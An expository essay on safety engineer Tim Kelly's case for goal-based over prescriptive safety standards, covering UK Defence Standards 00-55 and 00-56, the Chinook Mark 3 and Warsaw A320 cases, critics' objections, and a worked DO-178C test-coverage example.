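# Tim Kelly on goal-based and prescriptive safety standards

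## The two kinds of safety standard and the history of Defence Standard 00-56

Tim Kelly is a safety engineering researcher who worked at the University of York from January 1998 to June 2019. His subject is the written arguments engineers use to try to show that a dangerous system, such as an aircraft or a railway signalling scheme, is safe enough to use. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, Kelly arrived as a research student in 1994 and wrote a doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, which gives a step-by-step method for setting out such arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language a group at York had already begun to develop.

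Much of Kelly's work, often co-authored, relates to a disagreement about what regulators should demand. A prescriptive standard specifies the activities, techniques or forms of evidence that a developer must use. A goal-based standard specifies what the developer must achieve, and the developer chooses the means and must justify the choice. Kelly argued that standards should require developers to use explicit argument and evidence to show that a system is safe, and that following a prescribed process does not show this by itself.

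Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, explained the difference between prescriptive and goal-based rules using the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to install a rail one metre high along the edge, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling over it. Under the prescriptive rule, the owner has finished once the rail is up, and an inspector needs only a tape measure to check it. Under the goal-based rule, the owner may put up a rail, build a wall or close the path, but must then persuade the inspector that the chosen measure works, perhaps even for small children who could crawl under a rail. This makes the inspector's job harder, because judging an argument takes more skill than measuring a rail.

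Engineers meet that burden with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. These qualifications are needed because, as Kelly (2003) pointed out in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, absolute safety is unobtainable and almost anything, even a house brick, is unsafe in the wrong setting. Kelly divided a safety case into requirements, evidence, and the argument that connects them, and reported from experience of reviewing safety cases that engineers most often neglected the argument. A document called "the safety case" could therefore fail to meet the definition, because it contained hundreds of pages of failure analysis but no explanation of what the analysis proved.

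Kelly traced Europe's move towards safety cases to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. Both industries already had safety standards, but on Kelly's account the designers and operators had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety systematically. Penny and colleagues, two of whom worked for Britain's civil aviation regulator, added a legal reason. A company under prescriptive rules meets its obligations by carrying out the required actions, so after an accident the blame falls on whoever wrote the rules.

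### Process evidence and product evidence

The distinction between process and product evidence is often confused with the one between prescriptive and goal-based standards. Process evidence concerns how people built a system, including which tools they used, who reviewed the design and whether the team followed its plan. Product evidence concerns how the system itself behaves, and includes test results, analysis of the finished code and records of failures in service. Many rules in software standards concern how development is conducted, which encourages people to equate prescriptive standards with process evidence and goal-based standards with product evidence.

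The cliff example shows that this is wrong, because the rail rule is prescriptive but concerns only the product. The inspector measures the rail and doesn't check who put it up or how. A construction code that fixes the thickness of a steel wall works in the same way. Conversely, a developer under a goal-based standard may offer a lot of process evidence. Kelly's outline of a typical safety case report includes a section for this evidence, where the developer might defend the choice of a programming language or a testing regime.

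Kelly noted that engineers generally regard process arguments as weaker than product arguments, but that process arguments can add to a direct argument about the product. Penny and colleagues described a useful way of combining the two in SW01, draft British rules for air traffic software. SW01 separates direct evidence, which comes from measuring or analysing the software, from backing evidence, which gives reasons to trust the direct evidence. A test result is direct evidence that a radar display updates on time. Records showing that competent people ran the test, and on which version of the software, are backing evidence. So an engineer can favour goal-based standards and still want process records, and a regulator who distrusts process records can still write prescriptive rules about the product.

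### From the 1991 standards to Issue 4

Defence Standard 00-56 is the UK Ministry of Defence's main standard for system safety. It binds a supplier when the ministry writes it into a contract. For most of its history it has had a companion standard, Defence Standard 00-55, which deals with software.

The ministry issued both as interim standards in 1991. According to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, 00-56 governed hazard analysis and the safety classification of computer elements in defence equipment, while 00-55 governed the procurement of safety-critical software. Engineers used 00-56 to find out which software was dangerous and 00-55 to decide how to produce it. People fought over 00-55 because they disagreed about formal methods, techniques that use mathematical logic to specify a program and prove that it meets the specification. British software engineers also used the debate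 over the standard to air their hopes and fears for the field.

A second issue of 00-56 followed in 1996. The second issue of 00-55, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment*, came out on 1 August 1997. Kelly described 00-55 as containing many individual requirements on how to develop and assess critical software. But it also required a software safety case, with a reasoned justification based on objective evidence. British defence had therefore used safety cases alongside prescriptive rules for years before the goal-based standard arrived. Kelly reconciled the two by treating a prescriptive requirement as a third party's expression of a safety argument. Whoever wrote the rule had already reasoned that following it would bring some degree of safety, and the developer inherited that reasoning, usually without seeing it.

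Industry's experience with these standards led to calls for change. The consultancy Frazer-Nash surveyed the standards in 2001, and a workshop at Puckrup Hall discussed the subject that November. John McDermid, professor of software engineering at York and a frequent co-author of Kelly's, summarised the reviews in 2003 and outlined proposals for reworking the main standard, as he relates in *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards*.

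The result was Issue 3 of 00-56, an interim standard dated 17 December 2004 and released the following month. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, explained that the ministry had moved away from mandating specific processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems through safety cases, with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. One attraction was flexibility with commercial off-the-shelf components, which suppliers buy ready-made and cannot redevelop to follow a military standard. Hamilton expected difficulties because suppliers would have to learn to make safety claims and buyers would have to learn to judge them. Writing a goal-based standard for software had also been a challenge.

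On 29 April 2005 the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete. That left 00-56 to cover software as well as everything else.

The Ministry of Defence published Issue 4, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, on 1 June 2007. It clarified the text and dropped the interim label. The contractor must produce a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and must supply diverse evidence so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. The contractor must provide objective evidence where possible. The argument and evidence must be "commensurate" with the risk the system poses, its complexity and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances.

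Issue 4 was goal-based but still prescribed a good deal. A contractor had to appoint a project safety manager, set up a safety committee and keep a hazard log, which is a running record of hazards and possible accidents. To reduce a risk, the contractor had to eliminate the hazard if possible, add an engineered safeguard if not, and rely on measures based on human behaviour only as a last resort. The definition of "safe" was also partly prescriptive. It required the system to meet "relevant prescriptive safety requirements" and the contractor to demonstrate that risk was tolerable or better and as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The ministry had largely stopped dictating the technical work, such as the choice of design methods, analyses and tests. A supplier could ask to drop or replace a clause, but only by showing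 that this would harm neither safety nor the evidence for it.

### The Chinook Mark 3 and the missing guidance

The weak point was the word "commensurate". An official reviewing a supplier's safety case could not work out from it how much testing a cockpit display needed, or whether ten years of civil use would do instead. Part 2 of the standard held optional guidance, including a section on complex electronics, but it evidently did not settle the matter. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, including Kelly as fourth author, wrote in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* that there was no clear guidance on how to evaluate software's contribution to safety under Issue 4. They said this affected many projects and gave the example of the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team had struggled to determine the safety of the engine control and cockpit display software.

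The Chinook is a dramatic example, though the dates complicate its use as evidence about goal-based standards. The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) describes what went wrong with the order. In July 1995 the ministry decided that eight of the fourteen Chinooks it was buying should have better range, night vision and navigation. The eight would cost £259 million. The new displays turned out not to fit in the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force flew Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the budget did not cover one, so the ministry accepted a hybrid of old analogue instruments and new digital ones.

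The contract did not require anyone to analyse the avionics software to United Kingdom defence standards. Officials had thought this unnecessary because the new systems and displays were based on the Dutch ones, and they believed a safety case could argue from the similarity. That argument failed because no other Chinook had the hybrid cockpit, so knowledge of the Dutch helicopters did not carry over with enough certainty. By December 2001 the ministry had accepted all eight aircraft from the manufacturer. They met the contract but could not enter service. Pilots could fly them only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where they could steer by sight without relying on the flight displays, which ruled out everything except limited trials.

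Repairing the evidence afterwards was very hard. One of the main avionics contractors eventually indicated that it would allow access to some software data, but analysis would be slow and expensive, and the older software did not suit the techniques engineers use to confirm a robust design. The auditors put the extra cost of a usable helicopter at about £127 million. In March 2007 the ministry abandoned its first repair project and decided to convert the aircraft to roughly the standard of the ordinary Chinook fleet, as the National Audit Office later told the press. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee blamed much of the trouble on an "ill defined" contract that kept the ministry from easy access to the source code, according to the UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009).

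The ministry placed this order more than nine years before Issue 3, when 00-55 existed only in its interim 1991 edition, and the contract did not require software analysis to British standards. The goal-based standard did not yet exist and the ministry did not apply the prescriptive one, so neither can fairly be blamed for the original mistake. The case does support the narrower complaint by Menon and colleagues that Issue 4 gave a team inheriting software with thin evidence no way to decide whether the evidence was too thin. It also shows that safety cases are not necessarily the easy option. A goal-based standard permits arguments like the similarity argument, but this one failed because one premise was false, and by then the buyer had no contractual right to the information that might have supported a different argument.

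The ministry asked the Software Systems Engineering Initiative, based at York, to fill the gap. The group finished an interim "standard of best practice" in August 2009, written by Catherine Menon, Richard Hawkins and McDermid. Kelly's name is on the overview paper but not on the guidance.

Much of the guidance is based on the idea of an assurance deficit. Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about a system is true, and an assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge or evidence that lowers that confidence. Menon and colleagues considered such gaps almost inevitable, because nobody can know everything relevant to a program's safety. The Chinook is an example, although they do not describe it in these terms. The lack of evidence from the hybrid configuration was a deficit in assurance for the claim that the displays behaved correctly in that cockpit.

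An engineer using the method looks for deficits while building the argument, asking what information each step leaves out. The engineer then rates each deficit in two stages. The first is to judge how much the safety argument as a whole depends on the affected claim. A claim about a component that provides most of the risk reduction, such as a voter that compares the outputs of several channels, counts for more than one about a minor part. The second is to judge how much the missing information reduces confidence in that claim.

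The two answers together class the deficit as intolerable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. No saving can justify an intolerable deficit, while the engineer may leave a broadly acceptable one alone. The developer may accept a tolerable deficit only if the cost of closing it would be out of proportion to the benefit. Menon and colleagues modelled this on the familiar test for risk and called the aim "as confident as reasonably practicable". The engineer must also search for counter-evidence, meaning facts that would undermine the argument, since a gap in knowledge may conceal them. The analysis comes with a set of possible decisions for managers, ranging from continuing the development to stopping it.

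This was a real advance on "commensurate" because it set out what people should look for, in what order, and what they had to write down. It did not give a threshold, so an official who wanted to know how many hours of testing to demand would have found a disciplined way to think about the question, but no number. Menon and colleagues acknowledged that the same gap might be acceptable in one system and intolerable in another, so no standard pattern of argument could be judged sufficient in advance.

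### The return of 00-55 and the text of 2023

The ministry was not satisfied. In *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, Jolliffe (2014) recalled the expectation in 2005 that 00-56 would explain how to develop and buy safety-related software. That guidance had "proved elusive" despite several attempts to provide it, presumably including York's. Meanwhile, engineers kept downloading the obsolete 00-55, which remained among the most popular defence standards. Its popularity and the ministry's own need for clarity and consistency in buying software helped persuade officials to bring the standard back. The downloads do not show that the old rules made software safer, and some of those engineers may have been maintaining equipment bought under them.

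The title of the new 00-55 referred to "programmable elements", where the old one had referred to software. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional body, was advertising a workshop on the new standard by June 2014. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, lists versions dated December 2014, April 2016 and July 2021. In 2015 the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) moved to replace 00-56 Issue 4 with the re-issued 00-55 as the software requirement in its own airworthiness standard. One reason was that the new text dealt with security threats to safety-related systems, which the civil aviation documents the MAA also accepted did not explicitly cover.

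The evidence does not support reading the return of 00-55 as a retreat to prescription. *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, the University of York's 2021 statement of the influence of its research, identifies the "4+1 principles", York's general conditions for any software safety argument, as the basis of both 00-055 and 00-056 (the ministry had by then added a zero to the numbers). York wrote the statement for a national assessment of research and had every reason to claim influence, so "the basis" may overstate the role of the principles. The statement names McDermid as lead author of 00-056 and a contributor to 00-055. It mentions Kelly in connection with a different standard, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, whose British committee brought Kelly in to draft material on safety cases. Kelly's ideas may well have reached the defence standards through colleagues,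 but the statement does not identify Kelly as an author of either.

Part 1 of 00-056 reached Issue 8 on 14 October 2023. In its revision note to *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the Ministry of Defence describes the main change as replacing every "should" in the requirements with "shall", to avoid commercial ambiguity. "Should" marks a recommendation and "shall" an obligation, so the change makes the standard stricter. This does not necessarily make the standard more prescriptive, because a binding rule can still leave open how to comply. For example, "People shall be prevented from falling over the edge" sets an obligation without specifying the means.

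Contractors can still negotiate the requirements through what the ministry calls tailoring, which means removing or changing clauses that do not suit the contract. A bidder fills in a table showing which clauses it will meet in full and, for the rest, why its alternative is acceptable. Under the companion guidance, Part 2 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), contractors may propose tailoring, but the ministry makes the final decision.

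The safety case clause, 10.2, keeps the 2007 definition almost word for word. The contractor must show that its arguments and evidence are "sound, comprehensive and trustworthy", explain how it will deal with any remaining shortfalls, and justify its choice of methods for hazard analysis and design. It must also supply evidence of compliance with the relevant legislation and standards, so compliance with prescriptive rules is still part of the evidence in the case. The ministry encourages suppliers to use civil standards such as DO-178, the civil aviation guidance for airborne software, but a supplier that uses one must show that it is appropriate to the contract and make up for whatever it leaves out. In simpler cases, where a supplier can persuade the ministry that compliance with a regulation is enough by itself, many of the detailed engineering requirements may no longer apply.

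Issue 8 also requires suppliers to trace each safety requirement to its source and record evidence that the system meets it. The ministry acknowledges in the notes that, with machine learning, it may be impossible to trace a requirement through to the software that implements it. A supplier who cannot comply as written for this reason must provide an alternative argument that the system meets the requirement.

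## Kelly's case for goal-based standards and the objections to it

Kelly built the case for goal-based standards over more than a decade, usually with colleagues at York. It comes down to four premises:

1. Following a process graded by assurance level does not show that the product is safe.
2. The developer knows the system best and should carry the burden of justifying it.
3. Fixed rules suit familiar designs and fit others badly.
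4. A written argument exposes gaps that a checklist hides.

The premises are largely independent, and some of Kelly's sharpest critics accept the first while rejecting the third and doubting the fourth.

### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth wall and caught fire. The accident killed two people and injured 54. Kelly used the crash in the lecture slides *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance* to explain how software can do exactly what its designers specified and still contribute to a disaster.

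By Kelly's figures, which the slides label approximate, the aircraft touched down at 170 knots, 750 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. It had no braking for the next 12 seconds, after which it was 1,700 metres along the runway and still moving at 154 knots. It reached the end at about 70 knots.

The aircraft could slow down with spoilers (panels on the wings), wheel brakes and reverse thrust from the engines. These are dangerous in flight, so the software had to establish that the aircraft had landed before it would let them work. It relied on three signals: whether each main landing gear leg carried more than 12 tonnes, whether the wheels on either leg were turning faster than 72 knots, and whether the aircraft was less than 10 feet up. Reverse thrust required weight on both legs. In Kelly's simplified version, the rule for the spoilers and wheel brakes was:

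*braking allowed = wheels spinning OR (below 10 feet AND weight on both legs)*

The pilots expected a crosswind and landed with the aircraft banked, which put weight on only one leg. The wind had shifted behind them, but air traffic control had not told them. Standing water on the runway made the tyres skim, so the wheels did not spin up. The altitude signal was true and the other two were false, so the rule gave "false OR (true AND false)", which is false. The software therefore withheld braking even though the aircraft was on the ground.

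Kelly concluded that correctness is different from safety. The main systems all worked to specification, and more testing against that specification would have produced more passes. This supports the first premise well, but it supports goal-based standards themselves less strongly. The flaw was in the requirements, and the aviation guidance DO-178 assumes that a separate analysis of the whole aircraft has already supplied the safety requirements. It is also unclear whether someone writing a safety case would have found the flaw. Kelly noted that this combination of wind, water and a long landing might not have seemed credible beforehand.

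### The 4+1 principles

The slides use Warsaw to illustrate York's 4+1 principles, which Kelly gave as follows.

1. "Software safety requirements shall be defined to address the software contribution to system hazards." Engineers have to say specifically what the software could do wrong. An entry such as "control system fails" is too vague.
2. "The intent of the software safety requirements shall be maintained throughout requirements decomposition." At Warsaw the original requirement, to keep the braking systems off unless the aircraft was on the ground, was a good one. Its intent got lost when designers translated "on the ground" into sensor thresholds.
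3. "Software safety requirements shall be satisfied." Each requirement needs its own evidence. Kelly's example of failure is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, probably lost because its software shut down the descent engines too early. Its testers had not adequately tried the software against brief false signals of touchdown.
4. "Hazardous behaviour of the software has been identified and mitigated." The software must not do anything else that is unsafe. On a Boeing 777 that left Perth in 2005, a unit had correctly ignored a failed accelerometer, but its design let it forget the fault after a restart. When the back-up accelerometer also failed, the software went back to the broken one, and the pilot had to disengage the autopilot and return.

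Under the "+1", confidence in the other four must be "commensurate to the contribution of the software to system risk". Kelly kept it separate because it applies to all the others. Nobody can prove, for instance, that a list of safety requirements is complete, even with unlimited money, so engineers always have to decide how much assurance is enough.

The principles favour neither kind of standard. Kelly found the first three central to many existing standards, including prescriptive ones, but thought standards addressed the fourth and the "+1" less well.

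### Whether a good process makes a safe product

Prescriptive software standards typically assign the software an assurance level and require more rigorous work at higher levels. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aviation guidance, has 28 objectives at the lowest level that has any and 66 at the highest. In *Software Safety Arguments* (2002), Weaver, McDermid and Kelly questioned the assumption that software built to a higher level is less prone to critical failure. They argued that this assumption is often impossible to check even once the software is in use, because software's part in an accident is hard to detect and companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive.

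Habli, Hawkins and Kelly wrote in *Software safety* (2010) that the target for the most critical aviation software is one failure in a billion flying hours, but statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate only one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. They cited an estimate by Butler and Finelli that testing to the aviation target would take 114,155 years. Standards therefore require a rigorous process instead, which leaves what they called a "large inductive gap" between the quality of the work and the failure rate of the software. They also quoted a 2001 assessment by McDermid, which he did not regard as conclusive, that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce lower failure rates.

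DO-178B expressly warns against inferring a failure rate from a software level. Kelly discussed the warning in *Can Process-Based and Product-Based Approaches to Software Safety Certification be Reconciled?*, a paper in Redmill and Anderson's *Improvements in System Safety* (2008), and observed that many engineers still do so. The second issue of Defence Standard 00-56 had come closer to endorsing the inference by setting "claim limits", which capped how low a failure rate a developer could claim based on the level achieved. Kelly thought the idea was defensible in concept but hard to defend in detail, because in most cases nobody knew how development processes related to failure rates.

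The main objection is that the aviation system has worked. Rushby observed in *Explaining Software Certification* that certification "seems to work" for passenger aircraft, trains and nuclear power, with no major calamity caused by software, though perhaps less well for medical devices. Habli and colleagues acknowledged case studies based on operational data that suggest failure rates below one in ten million hours, far lower than testing could have shown in advance.

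Rushby's statement predates the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software acting on faulty sensor readings pushed the aircraft's nose down. Even without those crashes, a good safety record would not show which part of the system produced it. Aircraft makers also analyse hazards across the whole aircraft, and developers who follow DO-178 produce test results as well as records of process. Kelly's premise is therefore right about proof, because compliance with a process does not establish that a particular product is safe. But the record is a reason to be careful about replacing the process. Rushby thought it worth finding out how and why certification works before changing it, and Kelly's premise doesn't address that.

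### Whether the developer should make the case

Habli and colleagues saw an advantage in letting developers choose and defend their methods, because engineers could pick those suited to the evidence they needed instead of following a "one size fits all" process. An engineer who has spent years on a design usually knows more about how it might fail than a committee that wrote its rules before the design existed.

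But that engineer probably works for a company that wants approval. In his slides, Kelly lists confirmation bias among the problems with current safety case practice and attributes the criticism to Nancy Leveson, a prominent safety engineering researcher. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for reasons to think it is.

The Nimrod Review (2009), an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. In the slides, Kelly listed the problems as focus, outsourcing and scale, and added that the case lacked evidence. On this view, the Nimrod document didn't meet the safety case's own standard. That is fair, but it doesn't help a regulator much. If people can produce and accept a document that only looks like a safety case, the method needs some protection against that.

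Prescriptive standards do not remove the developer's interest either. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, requires source code to be readable and each module to be reviewed. A team could review its code only for errors, never ask whether anyone else could read it, and still report that it had complied. Both kinds of standard therefore need a capable, independent reviewer. The premise is a good reason to make developers explain their systems, but not to accept their explanations without checking them.

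### Unfamiliar designs and the example of civil engineering

Weaver and colleagues complained that the existing standards concentrated on new, conventionally written software and were poorly suited to old software, off-the-shelf software, and automatic code generators. Kelly added in the 2008 paper that prescribed processes could hold back better ways of working, and that approval in one industry did not carry over easily to another. For example, software that meets the highest level of DO-178B does not straightforwardly meet the highest level of IEC 61508.

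Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada took almost the opposite view. In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (2010), they pointed out that established branches of engineering rely on very detailed rules. For example, a Canadian code for concrete buildings specifies how to calculate the bending forces on a footing and which simplifying assumptions are acceptable when analysing a thin shell. It also requires the concrete in such shells to have a strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days. An inspector can check compliance objectively, and the rules allow for differences in engineers' ability.

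Maibaum and colleagues connected this to a distinction between normal design, in which engineers use established methods, and radical design, in which some element of the established method is missing. They argued that software engineers had avoided developing a normal design culture and that safety cases encouraged them to keep avoiding it. They also rejected the complaint that prescription stifles progress, because regulators can update prescriptive rules. They found it strange that advocates of safety cases seemed to value creativity over safety.

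This is a serious challenge to Kelly, but it does not defend DO-178, because the McMaster group thought that process "should be irrelevant" to certifying software, and went further than Kelly did. They wanted standards that prescribe properties of the product, like the rule about a rail on the cliff. It is hard to know what those standards should prescribe, however. The group admitted that identifying the relevant attributes of software and measuring its safety were unsolved problems, and that software engineering had very few accepted measures of product quality.

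At a meeting on software certification, a speaker made much the same point in *Objective vs Prescriptive Standards for Certification of Software Intensive Systems* (2011). A building code for retaining walls can rest on evidence and leave relatively little to professional judgement. The speaker argued that software is "not like retaining walls", and that a useful standard based on evidence seemed impossible without judgement and argument.

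The disagreement is partly about timing. If nobody yet knows which measurable properties make software safe, a regulator cannot write the software equivalent of the concrete code, and Kelly's premise holds for now. The McMaster group worries that engineers will never develop such a code if every project can choose its own methods. On Kelly's side, Weaver and colleagues had a partial answer: they were building a catalogue of reusable argument patterns for different kinds of software failure, a step towards normal design. Maibaum and colleagues thought that templates might help but would probably not be enough.

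### What a written argument reveals, and who has to read it

Suppose software must send a command by a deadline, and a late command would be dangerous. Weaver and colleagues divided the claim that the command will never be late into smaller claims. The component that sends the command must finish in time, the components that supply it must deliver their data in time, and the scheduler, which shares out processor time, must run the component at the right time. An engineer might support the first claim by analysing the longest time the component could take. The engineer would then tick a checklist item such as "timing analysis completed", but a diagram of the argument would show that the other two claims still had no support.

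They applied the same thinking to coverage. If a component depends on four resources and an analysis addresses two of them, it covers half the claim. A second analysis that also covers half may not complete it, because both may address the same two resources.

Kelly said that the Goal Structuring Notation, which presents safety arguments as diagrams, makes the structure of an argument clear but cannot ensure that the argument is good enough. Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion probable but does not guarantee it. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and reasonable reviewers may disagree. Kelly described subjectivity as one of the main difficulties of the approach and said that the aim was for the developer and the certifying authority to agree on a subjective position.

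Maibaum and colleagues saw this as a practical problem as much as a philosophical one. They argued that a certifier who sees different kinds of evidence and argument in every case has little chance to build expertise, and they predicted that regulators would be unable to cope with "hundreds of one off safety cases".

Habli and colleagues replied that prescriptive approaches are subjective too. Somebody has to judge that the prescribed process gives enough confidence in the product, and an explicit argument lets others see that judgement. This answers the charge of subjectivity but not the problem of workload, since criticising the judgement still takes time and skill. Kelly doubted that putting safety arguments into formal logic would solve that problem. A person would still have to assess a claim such as "all hazards have been identified", and formal notation might make the argument look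 more rigorous than it was.

Standard patterns would reduce the variety that reviewers face, but developers might then fill them in like a checklist. Kelly saw a similar risk in the guidance people wanted for 00-56. In 2008 he accepted that developers needed more help, but warned that the guidance could become a de facto standard and cancel out the benefit of a goal-based approach.

### How Kelly qualified the case

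In the 2008 paper, Kelly approved of using process evidence to support a particular item of evidence, much as SW01 does, and noted that several of DO-178B's objectives already served this purpose. Kelly questioned arguing directly from "we followed the process" to "the software is safe".

Habli and colleagues worked through an example of the software interlocks on an air-to-air missile, which help prevent it from launching too early. Test results support the claim that an interlock behaves correctly. A separate process argument supports the test results by showing that the testers were qualified and independent of the designers, that they generated and ran the tests systematically, and that they could trace each test to a safety requirement. The more the safety argument relies on the tests, the more rigorous the testing process must be.

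Kelly also thought that a developer following DO-178B could satisfy the core of a product-based approach if the software's requirements included every safety requirement. The guidance requires developers to trace requirements through to tests, so the process would then produce evidence for each one. This condition is hard to meet because safety requirements often describe what software must never do, and new ones emerge as designers make decisions. Kelly judged that manual review of requirements would almost certainly miss some safety requirements, and that developers would need to add techniques designed for finding hazards.

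Kelly also gave prescription some credit, listing its supporters' reasons: teams know what they have to do, managers can plan and cost the work, and a minimum standard "weeds out the cowboys". These are real advantages, particularly for an inexperienced supplier, and a goal-based standard does not automatically provide them.

The lecture slides separate three kinds of argument a developer may need. A risk argument explains how the design controls hazards, a confidence argument explains why the evidence can be trusted, and a compliance argument explains how the project met the applicable standards and laws where this is not obvious. A developer therefore has to argue for compliance, and Kelly warned against treating a standard as a "talisman of confidence". A team reviewing code under IEC 61508, for example, would have to explain why its review showed that the code was readable.

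In *Software Certification*, Kelly (2014) criticised people who thought compliance with standards was sufficient, although the standards were inconsistent with one another. He also criticised people who built assurance cases but ignored the experience contained in the standards. He considered it sensible to combine the two approaches, with developers drawing on that experience and then explaining why it is enough for the system in question. By then, his position was considerably more moderate than the four premises suggest when read alone.

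### Whether evidence can settle the dispute

Comparing the accident records of systems built under each kind of standard does not work well, because serious software failures are too rare. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explained that developers of safety-critical software do not expect the final checks to reveal faults, or the software to fail in service. Researchers therefore cannot evaluate a standard by measuring how far it reduces faults or failures.

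Rushby proposed instead to test a theory of how certification works. In this theory, an assessor's confidence that software contains no faults is used to make a cautious prediction of how long it will run without failing. If an assessor is justifiably 90 per cent confident that a program is free of faults, the chance that it never fails is at least 90 per cent however long it runs, because a fault-free program cannot fail. This would explain how work done before release can justify confidence over a period much longer than anyone could test. Researchers could also investigate whether meeting a standard justifies that initial confidence.

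Neither side had much evidence of this kind. Maibaum and colleagues called most software standards anecdotal and said that well-founded experiments were very rare. Kelly similarly noted in his slides that no significant body of evidence linked assurance levels to reductions in risk. His own 2008 argument relied on reasoning about what evidence can support and included no data showing that safety cases prevent accidents.

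The premise about written arguments would be the easiest to test. Researchers could plant known flaws in a set of evidence, give it to some reviewers with a checklist and to others with a safety argument, and count how many flaws each group found. They could also measure how often reviewers of the same argument agreed. Both experiments would produce enough results to analyze, though neither would show which kind of standard saves more lives.

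## The 2013 comparison of an assurance case with DO-178C

In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), Kelly and his York colleagues Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and McDermid took a published specification of an aircraft wheel braking system and worked out on paper two ways a developer could justify its software. The first was an assurance case, which is a safety case generalised to cover any property. The second was to follow DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the civil aviation guidance for airborne software.

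The York team hypothesised that the two approaches are complementary and compared them on five criteria: clarity, rationale, amenability to review, predictability and effort. Two people representing regulators or assessors and five developers commented on the criteria but not on the results, so the verdicts are the team's own.

The hypothesis that the two methods complement each other was easy to satisfy, because each only had to do something better than the other, and few people would expect one to be better on all five criteria. The details of the comparison are more informative because they show which evidence the approaches share and where they differ.

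### From the hazard to the tests

One danger the assurance case has to address is that the software fails to command braking. The York team set out the argument in GSN, which uses boxes for claims, circles for evidence and lines to show what supports what.

The argument follows the design from the top down. Engineers first turn the hazard into a safety requirement that the software must command braking when the pilots call for it. They then argue that the software's architecture, its division into modules, meets this requirement. Each module has its own narrower requirement. One might have to read the position of the brake pedals, and another to turn that reading into a command. At the lowest level, the engineers claim that the source code does what each module's design specifies, and they support these claims with test results.

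The structure came from reusable argument patterns that York had already developed. *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, by Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, with Kelly as fourth author, explained that the patterns apply conditions much like the 4+1 principles to every stage of the design. At each stage, engineers must show that they have introduced no hazardous errors and have dealt with anything that could still go wrong.

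They have to repeat this work because design decisions create new ways to fail. For example, once the braking software is split into modules, one module can send the pedal position too late for another to use, a failure nobody could have found by reading the original requirement.

The patterns also make engineers state what the software itself could do wrong. Hawkins and colleagues tried them on a prototype driverless vehicle that was supposed to keep to its last good path if it lost its GPS signal. This requirement did not specify whether hardware or software was responsible. The researchers restated it as a specific possible failure for the safety argument to rule out, namely that the software does not plan a safe path when the signal disappears.

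As in the missile example, the York team wrote a separate argument for trusting each item of evidence. A reviewer can follow the main argument about braking without reading about the testers' qualifications, and can look those up if a result seems doubtful.

### The same software under DO-178C

DO-178C grades software from Level A to Level E according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and DO-178C sets no objectives for Level E. In the braking system, the command channel, which produces the braking command, is Level A. The monitor, which checks the command channel, is Level B.

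The level determines which objectives the developer must meet. According to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the guidance consists of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that would show they have been satisfied.

At higher levels, developers mostly have to do more checking. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a report by NASA researchers for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), goes through the levels one by one. Level B adds six objectives to Level C on whether the software suits the computer it will run on and whether engineers can verify it. It also requires independent people to carry out more of the checks. Everything Level A adds to Level B concerns confidence that the software meets its requirements.

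Test coverage is one of the main differences between the two channels. Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure how thoroughly those tests exercised the code. Level B requires decision coverage, which means the tests must make every yes-or-no decision in the program come out both ways and must use every entry and exit point. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

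For example, suppose the command channel contained this simplified rule:

*command braking = on the ground AND (pedal pressed OR autobrake triggered)*

| Test | On the ground | Pedal pressed | Autobrake triggered | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | brake |
| 2 | false | true | false | do not brake |
| 3 | true | false | false | do not brake |
| 4 | true | false | true | brake |

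Tests 1 and 2 are enough for decision coverage of this rule, because one results in "brake" and the other in "do not brake". But neither test triggers the autobrake. If a programmer had accidentally written "autobrake *not* triggered", the software would still pass both tests.

MC/DC requires all four tests. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the pedal, and tests 3 and 4 only in the autobrake. The faulty program would brake in test 3 and fail to brake in test 4, so either test would reveal the mistake. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, and MC/DC needs only half of them. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC may need as few as 11 tests.

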